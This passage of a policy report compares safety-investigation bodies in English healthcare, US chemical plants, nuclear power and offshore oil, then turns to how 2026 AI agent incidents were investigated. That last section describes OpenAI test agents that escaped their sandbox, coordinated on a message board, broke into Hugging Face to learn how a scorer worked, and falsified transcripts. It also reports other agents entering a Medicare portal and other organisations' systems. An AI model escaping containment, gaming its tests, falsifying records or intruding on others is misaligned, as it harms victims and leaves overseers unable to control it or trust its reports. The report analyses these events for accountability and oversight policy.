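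These protections address a common fear. Nearly two-fifths of NHS staff say they don't feel safe raising concerns, according to *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) by Patient Safety Learning, a charity. An investigator that can't compel evidence may get very little. Before the government gave it legal powers in 2023, an inquiry into deaths in mental health care in Essex contacted about 14,000 current and former staff, and only 11 agreed to give evidence in person.

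The protection means that relatives can't read what staff said about a patient's death. While Parliament was debating the law, the ombudsman objected that it would be unable to see evidence relevant to its own cases. A trust's local investigation has no such protection, so a nurse may speak more freely to HSSIB about a national problem than to her own trust about a patient who died.

### The plan to move HSSIB into the regulator

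In a July 2025 review, Penny Dash, a doctor and senior NHS figure, recommended transferring HSSIB's work to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator that inspects and prosecutes healthcare providers. The government agreed and included the change in its Health Bill in May 2026.

The government set out its arguments in a fact sheet on patient safety, *Health Bill* (2026). Dash had found that investigations across the health system produced many recommendations without tangible improvement. The government expected providers to pay more attention to recommendations from their own regulator, and hoped that inspectors and investigators would learn from each other. A "discrete" unit within the CQC would keep the safe space, and normally only its members could see the protected evidence. The government also promised to wait for the CQC, which had serious problems of its own, to improve.

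There was a partial precedent. Since October 2023 the CQC has hosted a national programme that investigates certain deaths and severe brain injuries around childbirth. But that programme doesn't have HSSIB's legal safe space, so it is weak evidence about whether the CQC could have kept one.

The CQC itself raised some of the strongest objections. It warned that the investigation unit would hold information that the rest of the organisation didn't know about and couldn't act on, according to Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*. Suppose a surgeon told an investigator about a dangerous ward, and the CQC's inspectors then rated the hospital safe. If a patient died there, the public would reasonably ask why the CQC had ignored what it knew. Its board would also be accountable for a unit whose evidence it couldn't fully see. According to Patient Safety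 Learning, the CQC told MPs that its regulators might apply to a court to use a report while its investigators opposed the application.

HSSIB's Dr Benneyworth told the MPs examining the bill that organisations now invite HSSIB in, and that she worried this might change, according to TheyWorkForYou's record of the session, *Examination of Witness*. She asked for freedom to choose cases and make recommendations to any part of the system, and for clearer protection of evidence. An investigator inside the CQC might have had to criticise its own employer, the problem South Africa's air accident investigators faced.

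The government was right that HSSIB's recommendations often have too little effect, but the merger was a doubtful remedy. Providers listen to a regulator partly because it can punish them, but that power also gives staff a reason to keep quiet. The government could instead have published which recommendations the NHS had accepted and carried out, or asked CQC inspectors to check on them.

In August the health department was still defending the plan to transfer the functions of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). It dropped the plan in October, after the bill had reached the House of Lords, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). On 22 October the government added "preserving HSSIB's current status in legislation" to its summary of the bill, the Department of Health and Social Care's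 *Health Bill* (2026). HSSIB remains separate for now, but the bill was still in the Lords in mid-November, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026), so Parliament could in principle change it again.

### The two systems compared

| | US chemical plants | English hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the cases? | Federal rules define what the company must investigate. The CSB picks its own cases from those reported to it. | The trust picks most of its cases under an agreed plan, and a few kinds are compulsory. HSSIB picks its own, but the health secretary can direct it. |
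| Does the state see the local report? | Not routinely. Inspectors and the CSB can demand it. | Trusts are public bodies, and commissioners oversee their systems. HSSIB doesn't routinely receive or check the reports. |
| Can the national investigator take over? | It can investigate alongside the company, whose own duty continues. | It can investigate alongside the trust. In some maternity cases the national programme replaces the trust's investigation. |
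| What happens if its budget is cut? | Fewer or later CSB reports. Companies must still investigate. | Fewer HSSIB reports. Trusts must still investigate. |

The American rule on which incidents to investigate is harder to evade in a written plan, since a company can't leave out a type of explosion. But a company can still ignore its near misses, as happened at Texas City. English trusts have more discretion, which saves work on repetitive cases but lets a defensive trust easily avoid awkward ones.

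Neither national investigator has a general power to take over investigations, like the one the AAIB has for British gliding accidents. In both systems a second investigation can start alongside the first, but the national investigator is not required to step in when the local investigator has an obvious conflict of interest. The exception is the maternity programme, which takes cases that meet fixed medical criteria, so a trust has less opportunity to keep a case by calling it minor.

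Both countries could get more from the local reports at little cost. If American companies had to send the CSB their finished report on each accident they already notify it about, the agency would receive about two a week. One or two experienced people could read them all, compare plants with similar equipment, and ask for a full investigation when a report covered only the operator's mistake. Companies might write more cautiously if they knew the state would read their reports, and their lawyers would get involved. But the CSB would still learn more from a cautious report than from a notification.

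Cutting the national investigator's budget would do less damage for chemical plants and hospitals than for Australian recreational flying, because companies and hospital trusts would keep investigating. The loss would be harder to notice, because there would be almost as many investigations but their conclusions would be less likely to be tested by anyone independent.

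## Industry-funded safety bodies in nuclear power and offshore oil

RAAus investigated fatal crashes on a small budget, and it had approved some of the pilots whose deaths it examined. It may have failed because it belonged to the industry, or because it lacked money and power. American nuclear power helps separate these explanations, because utilities there fund a safety body that has plenty of money and influence. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, a presidential commission urged oil companies to create a similar body, but they created a much weaker one.

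### How the nuclear industry's body works

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made a similar mistake but recovered in time. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. Later in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to share such lessons.

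Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since then. INPO has 22 members, and its board consists of their chief executives and INPO's own. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO reported an operating budget of about US$110 million, mostly from dues based on how many sites and reactors each member has. It employs about 305 people. Staff on loan, mainly from the utilities, usually stay for 18 to 24 months and bring the total to about 375. INPO also expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations* show that it spent slightly more in 2024, US$113.1 million.

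The Congressional Research Service (2025) counted 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, so INPO spends about US$1.2 million per reactor each year. This figure slightly overstates spending on American reactors, because INPO also runs a regional centre that serves some foreign plants. INPO's budget is nearly eight times that of the Chemical Safety Board and about three-quarters of the NTSB's, although INPO's also covers inspections, training and advice. In 2007 it was US$81.6 million. Adjusted for inflation, spending per reactor has hardly changed since then, so the utilities have kept paying through some financially difficult years.

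INPO visits each plant about every two years. Every second visit is a full peer review, in which 18 to 25 experts examine the plant and watch its control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. Since 2021, a core team of four has made the visits in between, and INPO enlarges the team where it sees problems. INPO scores each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade. The visiting team gives its results to the utility's chief executive at a closing meeting.

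After an incident, the plant normally investigates and INPO analyses the result. Members must send a first record of the most urgent events within six business days and a complete one within 90 days. INPO compares these reports across the industry and circulates the lessons. Its two highest grades of report contain recommendations that every member must act on, and its inspectors later check whether members have done so. No organisation does the same for the reports that American chemical companies write about their own accidents.

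INPO can't fine a utility or close a plant. If a member ignores it, INPO's chief executive can go to the member's chief executive, then to the member's board, and finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer, considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums, and a suspended utility could find it hard to get insured at all.

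If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility has not reported it, INPO must also make sure that the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), finds out.

### Why utilities put up with it

In the best-known explanation, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that a serious accident at one nuclear plant threatens every operator, which gives each company a reason to care how the others behave. He based his account on more than a hundred interviews.

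The public tends to judge nuclear power as a whole, so a careful utility can suffer for a careless one's mistakes. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must also help pay for it, up to a limit of more than US$150 million per reactor. The blogger Devanney argues that this makes the utilities each other's insurers, and that the Three Mile Island accident made them realize this.

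Rees also stressed that a government regulator, the NRC, stands behind INPO. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's criticism had much more force once the NRC had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The following January, with the reactors still idle, INPO's president sent the utility a scathing letter about its management, and its two most senior executives soon left.

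Both supports are now under some strain. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several reactor start-ups have been reluctant to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. TerraPower has since become the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself, in July (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026).

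Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have proposed changes to reactor inspections, partly to meet a presidential order to "reduce unnecessary burdens". Camacho reported that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh also called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But if Rees was right that INPO is effective partly because utilities fear the NRC, then INPO's success is a risky reason to weaken the NRC.

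### Whether INPO has made plants safer

American nuclear plants have improved. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, according to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By 2007, the median plant's output was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven. No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

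It is much harder to tell how much of this was due to INPO. Every utility joined at the start, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules and enforcement after 1979. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. Utilities also had commercial reasons to improve, because an idle reactor earns nothing. The closure of some of the worst plants raised the averages too.

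Camacho cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such modelling depends on an assumption about what would have happened without INPO. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that the utilities' own teams deserved most of the credit. The evidence suggests that a well-funded industry body is compatible with a very good safety record and probably contributed to it.

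### Secrecy, dependence and Davis-Besse

INPO keeps its plant evaluations and scores confidential, and its members avoid using them in lawsuits. It argues that staff would be less frank if outsiders could read what they said. England's HSSIB protects witnesses' evidence for the same reason, but it publishes its final reports. In 1992, a federal appeals court held that the NRC could withhold INPO's reports on safety events from a campaign group that wanted copies, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make them public.

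Plants must report significant events to the NRC, which publishes the reports, but outsiders can't check INPO's judgements. INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events", which could lead to worse ones, between 2021 and 2030. In January 2025 it called this target challenging, but a year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both statements could be true if the early targets were easy, but outsiders can't readily find out whether they were.

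INPO also depends on the people it inspects. Utility chief executives approve its dues and elect its president, who received about US$7.6 million in 2024, plus US$3.2 million in other compensation. His pay also jumped in 2021, so these figures probably include money earned over several years. Such salaries help INPO hire people whom chief executives respect, but they also give those people a reason to keep the board's approval. Inspectors on loan from the industry will soon return to it and may not want to offend a future employer. INPO's advisory council of outsiders has no power over the board.

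INPO's hardest test came in 2002, again at Davis-Besse. Workers repairing cracked nozzles on top of the reactor found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure water inside. Managers had seen rust-coloured deposits on the reactor in 2000 but restarted it without removing them all. The steel had probably been corroding for at least four years. INPO evaluated each plant about every two years, so its teams had probably visited at least once while the hole was growing.

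Lack of money can't explain why INPO missed the problem at Davis-Besse. Its ties to the industry might, but the NRC had no such ties and missed it too. A state body can evidently share an industry's priorities without being part of it. The NRC had wanted plants like Davis-Besse to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner expense.

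INPO responded quickly once the damage was known. In a 2002 report on the plant's weak safety culture, it told its members to discuss the case with all their nuclear managers and supervisors, assess their own safety culture, and resolve any plant conditions they could not readily explain. INPO then checked what every plant had done, and in 2003 it began special inspections for this kind of corrosion. This is the strongest evidence that INPO can spread lessons, since the changes reached every American nuclear plant.

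INPO was less open about its own part. Its 2007 account called Davis-Besse a "defining moment" for the industry, but it focused on the plant's failings and included little about what INPO's inspectors had seen there. The plant's INPO scores from before 2002 were confidential, so it is hard to know whether INPO warned the owner and was ignored or noticed nothing.

### What offshore oil built instead

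On 20 April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. BP, which was in charge of the well, carried out its own investigation, which a presidential commission judged extremely narrow in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its report on the disaster. The commission's engineering adviser, Richard Sears, said BP seemed to think the accident happened at 9:49 that evening, but in some ways it began when BP designed the well in early 2009. An engineering professor on a separate inquiry complained that BP had ignored fatigue, long shifts and its own safety culture.

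BP could have afforded a much broader investigation, but its wealth had not made it more willing to examine its own management. Its first report on the Texas City explosion had also concentrated on the people nearest the accident.

The commission concluded that the industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, but that government could not do this alone. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that the commission asked whether oil companies could create a body like INPO "as a supplement to government oversight". Petroleum News reported that the commission recommended they try, though it recognised that such a fragmented industry would have to adapt the model. The commission thought the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, was a poor candidate for this role because it lobbied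 against regulation.

The industry formed the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, and API ran it. The Center helps companies with the management systems that federal rules require, accredits the outside firms that audit those systems, and shares lessons from incidents. Membership is voluntary, and the Center doesn't send its own teams to score each rig and report to the owner's chief executive.

In *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* (2016), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, repeated the call for an independent safety organisation with no advocacy role. They suggested separating the Center from API and requiring every organisation working offshore to join, according to WorkBoat's *Report offshore safety culture reform must go further*. Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*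 (2016) reports the reply of the Center's director, Charlie Williams. He said he would love everybody to be a member, but that existing members already accounted for a significant share of offshore work and others could use the Center's tools. API still administered the Center six years later, according to Winter's *Safety first, safety always* (2022).

The specialist blog Bud's Offshore Energy credits the Center with improving companies' safety management and spreading good practice, but faults it for not gathering enough data to assess how safe the industry is. That is a serious weakness in a body meant to learn from incidents. Its practical effect is unclear, because the United States seems to have had no offshore blowout on the same scale since.

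Oil companies had weaker reasons than the utilities to accept a strong safety body. They compete for drilling rights and guard their technology, and a single rig may involve an operator, a rig owner and several contractors. BP's accident in 2010 hurt other companies because the government stopped most deepwater drilling for about five months. But BP and its partners paid most of the costs, which for BP alone exceeded US$60 billion. Large oil companies can also insure themselves, which leaves insurers less able to enforce a safety body's ratings.

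### Conditions for an effective industry body

The two industries suggest five conditions, though two cases can't establish how much each one matters.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Offshore oil | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every operator belongs and pays | Yes, although some newcomers hesitate | No | Evidence for steady funding. INPO's spending per reactor has held up since 2007. |
| One company's accident hurts the others | Strongly | Briefly, in 2010 | Evidence that this led utilities to create INPO. That it keeps them candid is mainly argument. |
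| Poor performers face a penalty | Pressure from other chief executives, and higher premiums | Little from the Center | Some evidence from Peach Bottom. The effect of insurance is mostly argument. |
| A strong regulator stands behind the body | The NRC can close a plant | The regulator was weak before 2010, and the government has since replaced it | Peach Bottom is good evidence, but only one case. |
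| The body does not lobby | INPO stays out of it | API runs the Center | Argument, from the commission and the National Academies |

Confidentiality may be a sixth condition, though this also rests on argument. INPO's members share a great deal of information in private, but nobody has been able to test whether they would share less if INPO published its findings.

INPO is strong evidence that a safety body can belong to its industry and still work, but it doesn't show that more money would have cured RAAus's problem. The NRC licenses nuclear plants and their operators, so INPO rarely has to ask whether its own approval helped cause an accident. The nearest exception is its work on training, where a separate board decides whether to accredit each programme, and at least three of the five members who hear a case come from outside the utilities. With more money, RAAus could have hired better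 engineers, but it would still have had a reason to keep quiet about Farrell's certificate.

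## How AI incidents are investigated now

INPO analyses incidents at every American nuclear plant and checks that the other plants act on the lessons. AI developers have no equivalent body. In 2026, several companies' AI agents (models that use software tools to work through tasks by themselves) broke into other organisations' computers. The main inquiry into each break-in was usually a developer-run review, in which the company whose system was involved investigates the incident or commissions someone else to investigate it. The developer is well placed to investigate because it holds the logs and employs the people who built the model. But it also decides how much outsiders see, unless someone with legal power makes it hand over more.

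### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. Some of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat, improvised a message board, and reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using flaws in its systems and login details they had found online. They copied source code, credentials and some private data.

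Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut the agents off on its own. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

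| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Testing and training continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents that were using a message board and moving through the research network | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone had gained administrator control of the package service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
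| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

The two companies confirmed the connection by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and both companies had come across the same outside account. An airline normally knows when one of its aircraft has crashed, but Hugging Face, the victim, had described the attack publicly before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. The investigation therefore depended on Hugging Face having kept good records.

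The missed warnings made headlines, including Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some OpenAI staff knew about the message board by 27 June, but the company wrote that more than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know. The information apparently did not reach OpenAI's senior managers in time, whereas RAAus's senior managers in the Farrell case had the damaging information and kept it from the court.

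OpenAI disclosed these failures itself and acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. This counts in favour of developer-run reviews, because an outsider might never have known to ask about one piece of on-call advice in June. But OpenAI recorded that advice without giving the reasons for it, and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

### What the outside reviewers found

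In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI attributed the attack to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI said the models had been trying to solve the hacking test. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives had demanded more detail and that OpenAI had promised a full technical report.

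METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, argued that companies should log such incidents and preferably let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder. On 29 July it agreed terms with OpenAI for a review of this incident. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the review. They published a joint report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day that OpenAI published its own.

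The reviewers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had already disclosed the board on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

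The reviewers also explained the agents' motive differently. Early reports described agents looking for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues wrote that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make a dishonest answer look legitimate. OpenAI continued to emphasise the search for solutions and other useful material. Both motives may have been present, but they call for different remedies. Better protection for the answers would do little to stop an agent that already has them and wants to hide how it got them.

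The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale as far as the reviewers could see. The false entries seemed meant to fool the scorer rather than OpenAI's staff, but anyone investigating the agents has to rely on the same transcripts.

OpenAI corrected some points itself. By August it was describing the main model as a research prototype, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had never intended to release. It also reported that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such revisions are not a failure if the company dates and explains them. This seems right, since air accident investigators also revise early findings. But a developer's first report, unlike an investigator's, may affect its own sales and any lawsuits against it.

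### How much the reviewers could see

Four teams examined the attack in some depth, under very different terms.

| Investigator | Evidence | Time | Who set the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own servers and logs, with outside forensic help | About two weeks to a technical account | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Its own systems, models and staff | Just over five weeks to a technical report | OpenAI, with a board committee overseeing the work |
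| CrowdStrike, a security company | What OpenAI and its lawyers supplied | Not public | OpenAI, which retained it to assist its lawyers |
| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers | Six days at OpenAI | OpenAI and the reviewers, by agreement |

Of the four, only Hugging Face had substantial evidence outside OpenAI's control. Its staff could reconstruct what the agents had done on its servers, and one staff member told Fortune (2026) that the intruder "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But Hugging Face could not see the agents' instructions or recorded reasoning.

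CrowdStrike's role is harder to assess because the firm does not seem to have published a report of its own, though OpenAI said it had helped to validate OpenAI's key findings. American companies often have their lawyers retain technical experts, partly because this may let them keep the experts' work confidential if someone sues. This legal precaution is normal, but it makes the work less useful as a public check.

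METR and Redwood had far better access to the agents' reasoning than any outsider could have had without OpenAI's help. OpenAI first offered two days and about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the reviewers pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The reviewers then traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that had sent them, and concluded that the transcripts covered the vast majority of the relevant activity.

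The reviewers could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model, or rerun it under slightly different conditions to see what had caused the behaviour, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model. Agents had gained administrator access to the package service by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board. The reviewers therefore could not rule out that agents had altered the records in an important way, though they thought it unlikely.

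Three people could not read more than a thousand extremely long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the reading to AI. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case, the analysing model did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The reviewers found no sign that this was deliberate, but investigators would do better to use at least one model from another developer.

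The analysis used about US$400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. This is roughly A$600,000, more than the A$520,000 that an average ATSB investigation would cost if the bureau did nothing but investigate. The credits are valued at list prices, so they probably cost OpenAI less, but a public investigator might have to pay full price.

METR took no payment, and the reviewers reached their own conclusions. But the agreement limited them to seven questions about matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and cooperation. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded:

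- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the agents had compromised its systems
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI had investigated and what it planned to change

These are most of the questions about the company's own decisions. For example, the reviewers had no mandate to test OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

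OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The reviewers stated that they had said so wherever OpenAI removed something important. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

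The outside experts in this investigation worked within limits they had negotiated with the developer, whereas in the NTSB's party system the manufacturer supplies experts and a state investigator decides what to ask. The result was still valuable, and it came out 44 days after the attack ended, compared with 27 months for the ATSB's investigation of the Sea World collision. A state investigator with full legal powers but nobody able to interpret the transcripts might well have learned less.

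### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack began, an OpenAI agent researching Australian health data got into a non-public portal with statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has called the incident minor.

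OpenAI had a record of the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on documents tabled in parliament on 23 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but they did not discuss the incident. On 10 September OpenAI sent five paragraphs to a general email address at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reported that staff there checked the inbox once a day. The prime minister's office did not learn of the incident for another nine days.

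Up to 55 days passed before OpenAI knew about the incident, at least 29 more passed before it told the government, and another 9 passed within the government. A legal reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days. Finding out sooner would have required better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia, and a designated office to receive such reports might have avoided the last delay.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*. OpenAI had since changed its practice and would notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. The week before the hearing, it had told the New South Wales government about another breach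 within 48 hours. This suggests the earlier delay was largely due to company policy.

No police investigation followed. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government ordered a rapid review instead. In November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including a duty to report incidents within a set time and a new AI safety regulator. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Until then, developers can largely decide whether to disclose such a breach in Australia.

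### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, the Anadolu news agency reported. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian hearing that after the Hugging Face attack the company had searched hundreds of millions of interaction records for similar breaches of Australian government services and found none, according to TVN24.

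A search on that scale is useful, and no outsider could do it without the company's cooperation. But it can only find what the company recorded and knew to look for, and the public has to trust the company's account of how it searched.

In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed agents escaping from tests, and that the others' silence did not prove they had had no such incidents. By early September, the lawyers Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena were able to include Meta among the companies that had disclosed escapes, in a Guardian article reported by Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). The Meta case arose at Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models. Google also had a case there but confirmed it only after press reports.

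When a contractor runs the test, the evidence is divided. The developer knows how it trained the model, the contractor has the test records, and the victim has its own server logs. Each may reasonably expect another to report the incident. Developers that have disclosed incidents may also look less safe than those that have not, because they were more open.

### What the law requires

Europe, California and New York have each passed laws that require developers to report some AI incidents. The main duties, as of December 2026, are these:

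| Law | Reportable events | Recipient | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In force since August 2025 |
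| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine | The same kinds of serious incident | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | In practice, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most powerful models | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
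| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving the most powerful models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED, because the law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes tests designed to produce that behaviour. A test of hacking is not obviously a test of deception, so this exclusion might not apply to the attack. But the law was plainly not written with this kind of incident in mind. Even when a developer must report an incident, it reports to the state and not to the public.

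How European rules apply is less clear. The AI Act's list of serious harms does not mention hacking, though an attack could seriously harm property. The voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. However, the Act's duties are aimed at models that companies put on the market, and most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never put on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, played a smaller part.

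The thresholds in all these laws depend heavily on the harm done. In aviation, by contrast, ICAO requires an investigation of a near miss in a large aircraft even if nobody is hurt. An AI agent that breaks into a company's systems and finds nothing worth taking may reveal the same weakness as one that shuts down a hospital.

### Reports, audits and investigations

A duty to report means that the state hears about an incident, but investigating it also requires the power to demand logs and interview staff, such as an engineer who dismissed an alert. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but has little power to investigate them. SB 53 does not equip it to seize records or question staff, and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

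The European Commission has considerably more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by demanding documents, evaluating the models and fining companies that refuse to cooperate. These are the strongest powers of their kind in the laws compared here. But the Commission is the regulator, so when investigating an incident it might have to consider whether its own supervision had been too weak, as CASA might have had to after the Sea World collision. It also has no general duty to publish an explanation of each serious incident.

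Auditors check a company's practices against a standard, usually on an agreed schedule. They might prevent an incident by finding, for example, that a developer has no proper procedure for escalating alerts, but they do not normally reconstruct how a particular incident happened.

Embedded evaluators would work inside a company daily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to admitting them. OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could have seen the June alert and asked why the test was still running, which no investigator arriving in late July could do. The evaluator would also already know the systems when an incident happened. However, they may have approved the safeguards that failed, and would then be more a witness than an investigator.

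The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader but weaker. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. It could still improve how companies prepare for incidents, but a company that withheld its logs from an auditor would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

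### Who can compel evidence

Arnold and Llerena argued in September that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and called for a federal investigator. As far as they knew, only people with OpenAI's consent had examined the incident, Common Dreams reported. Officials with legal powers have since taken more interest, but none is responsible for explaining the incident so that other developers can prevent similar ones.

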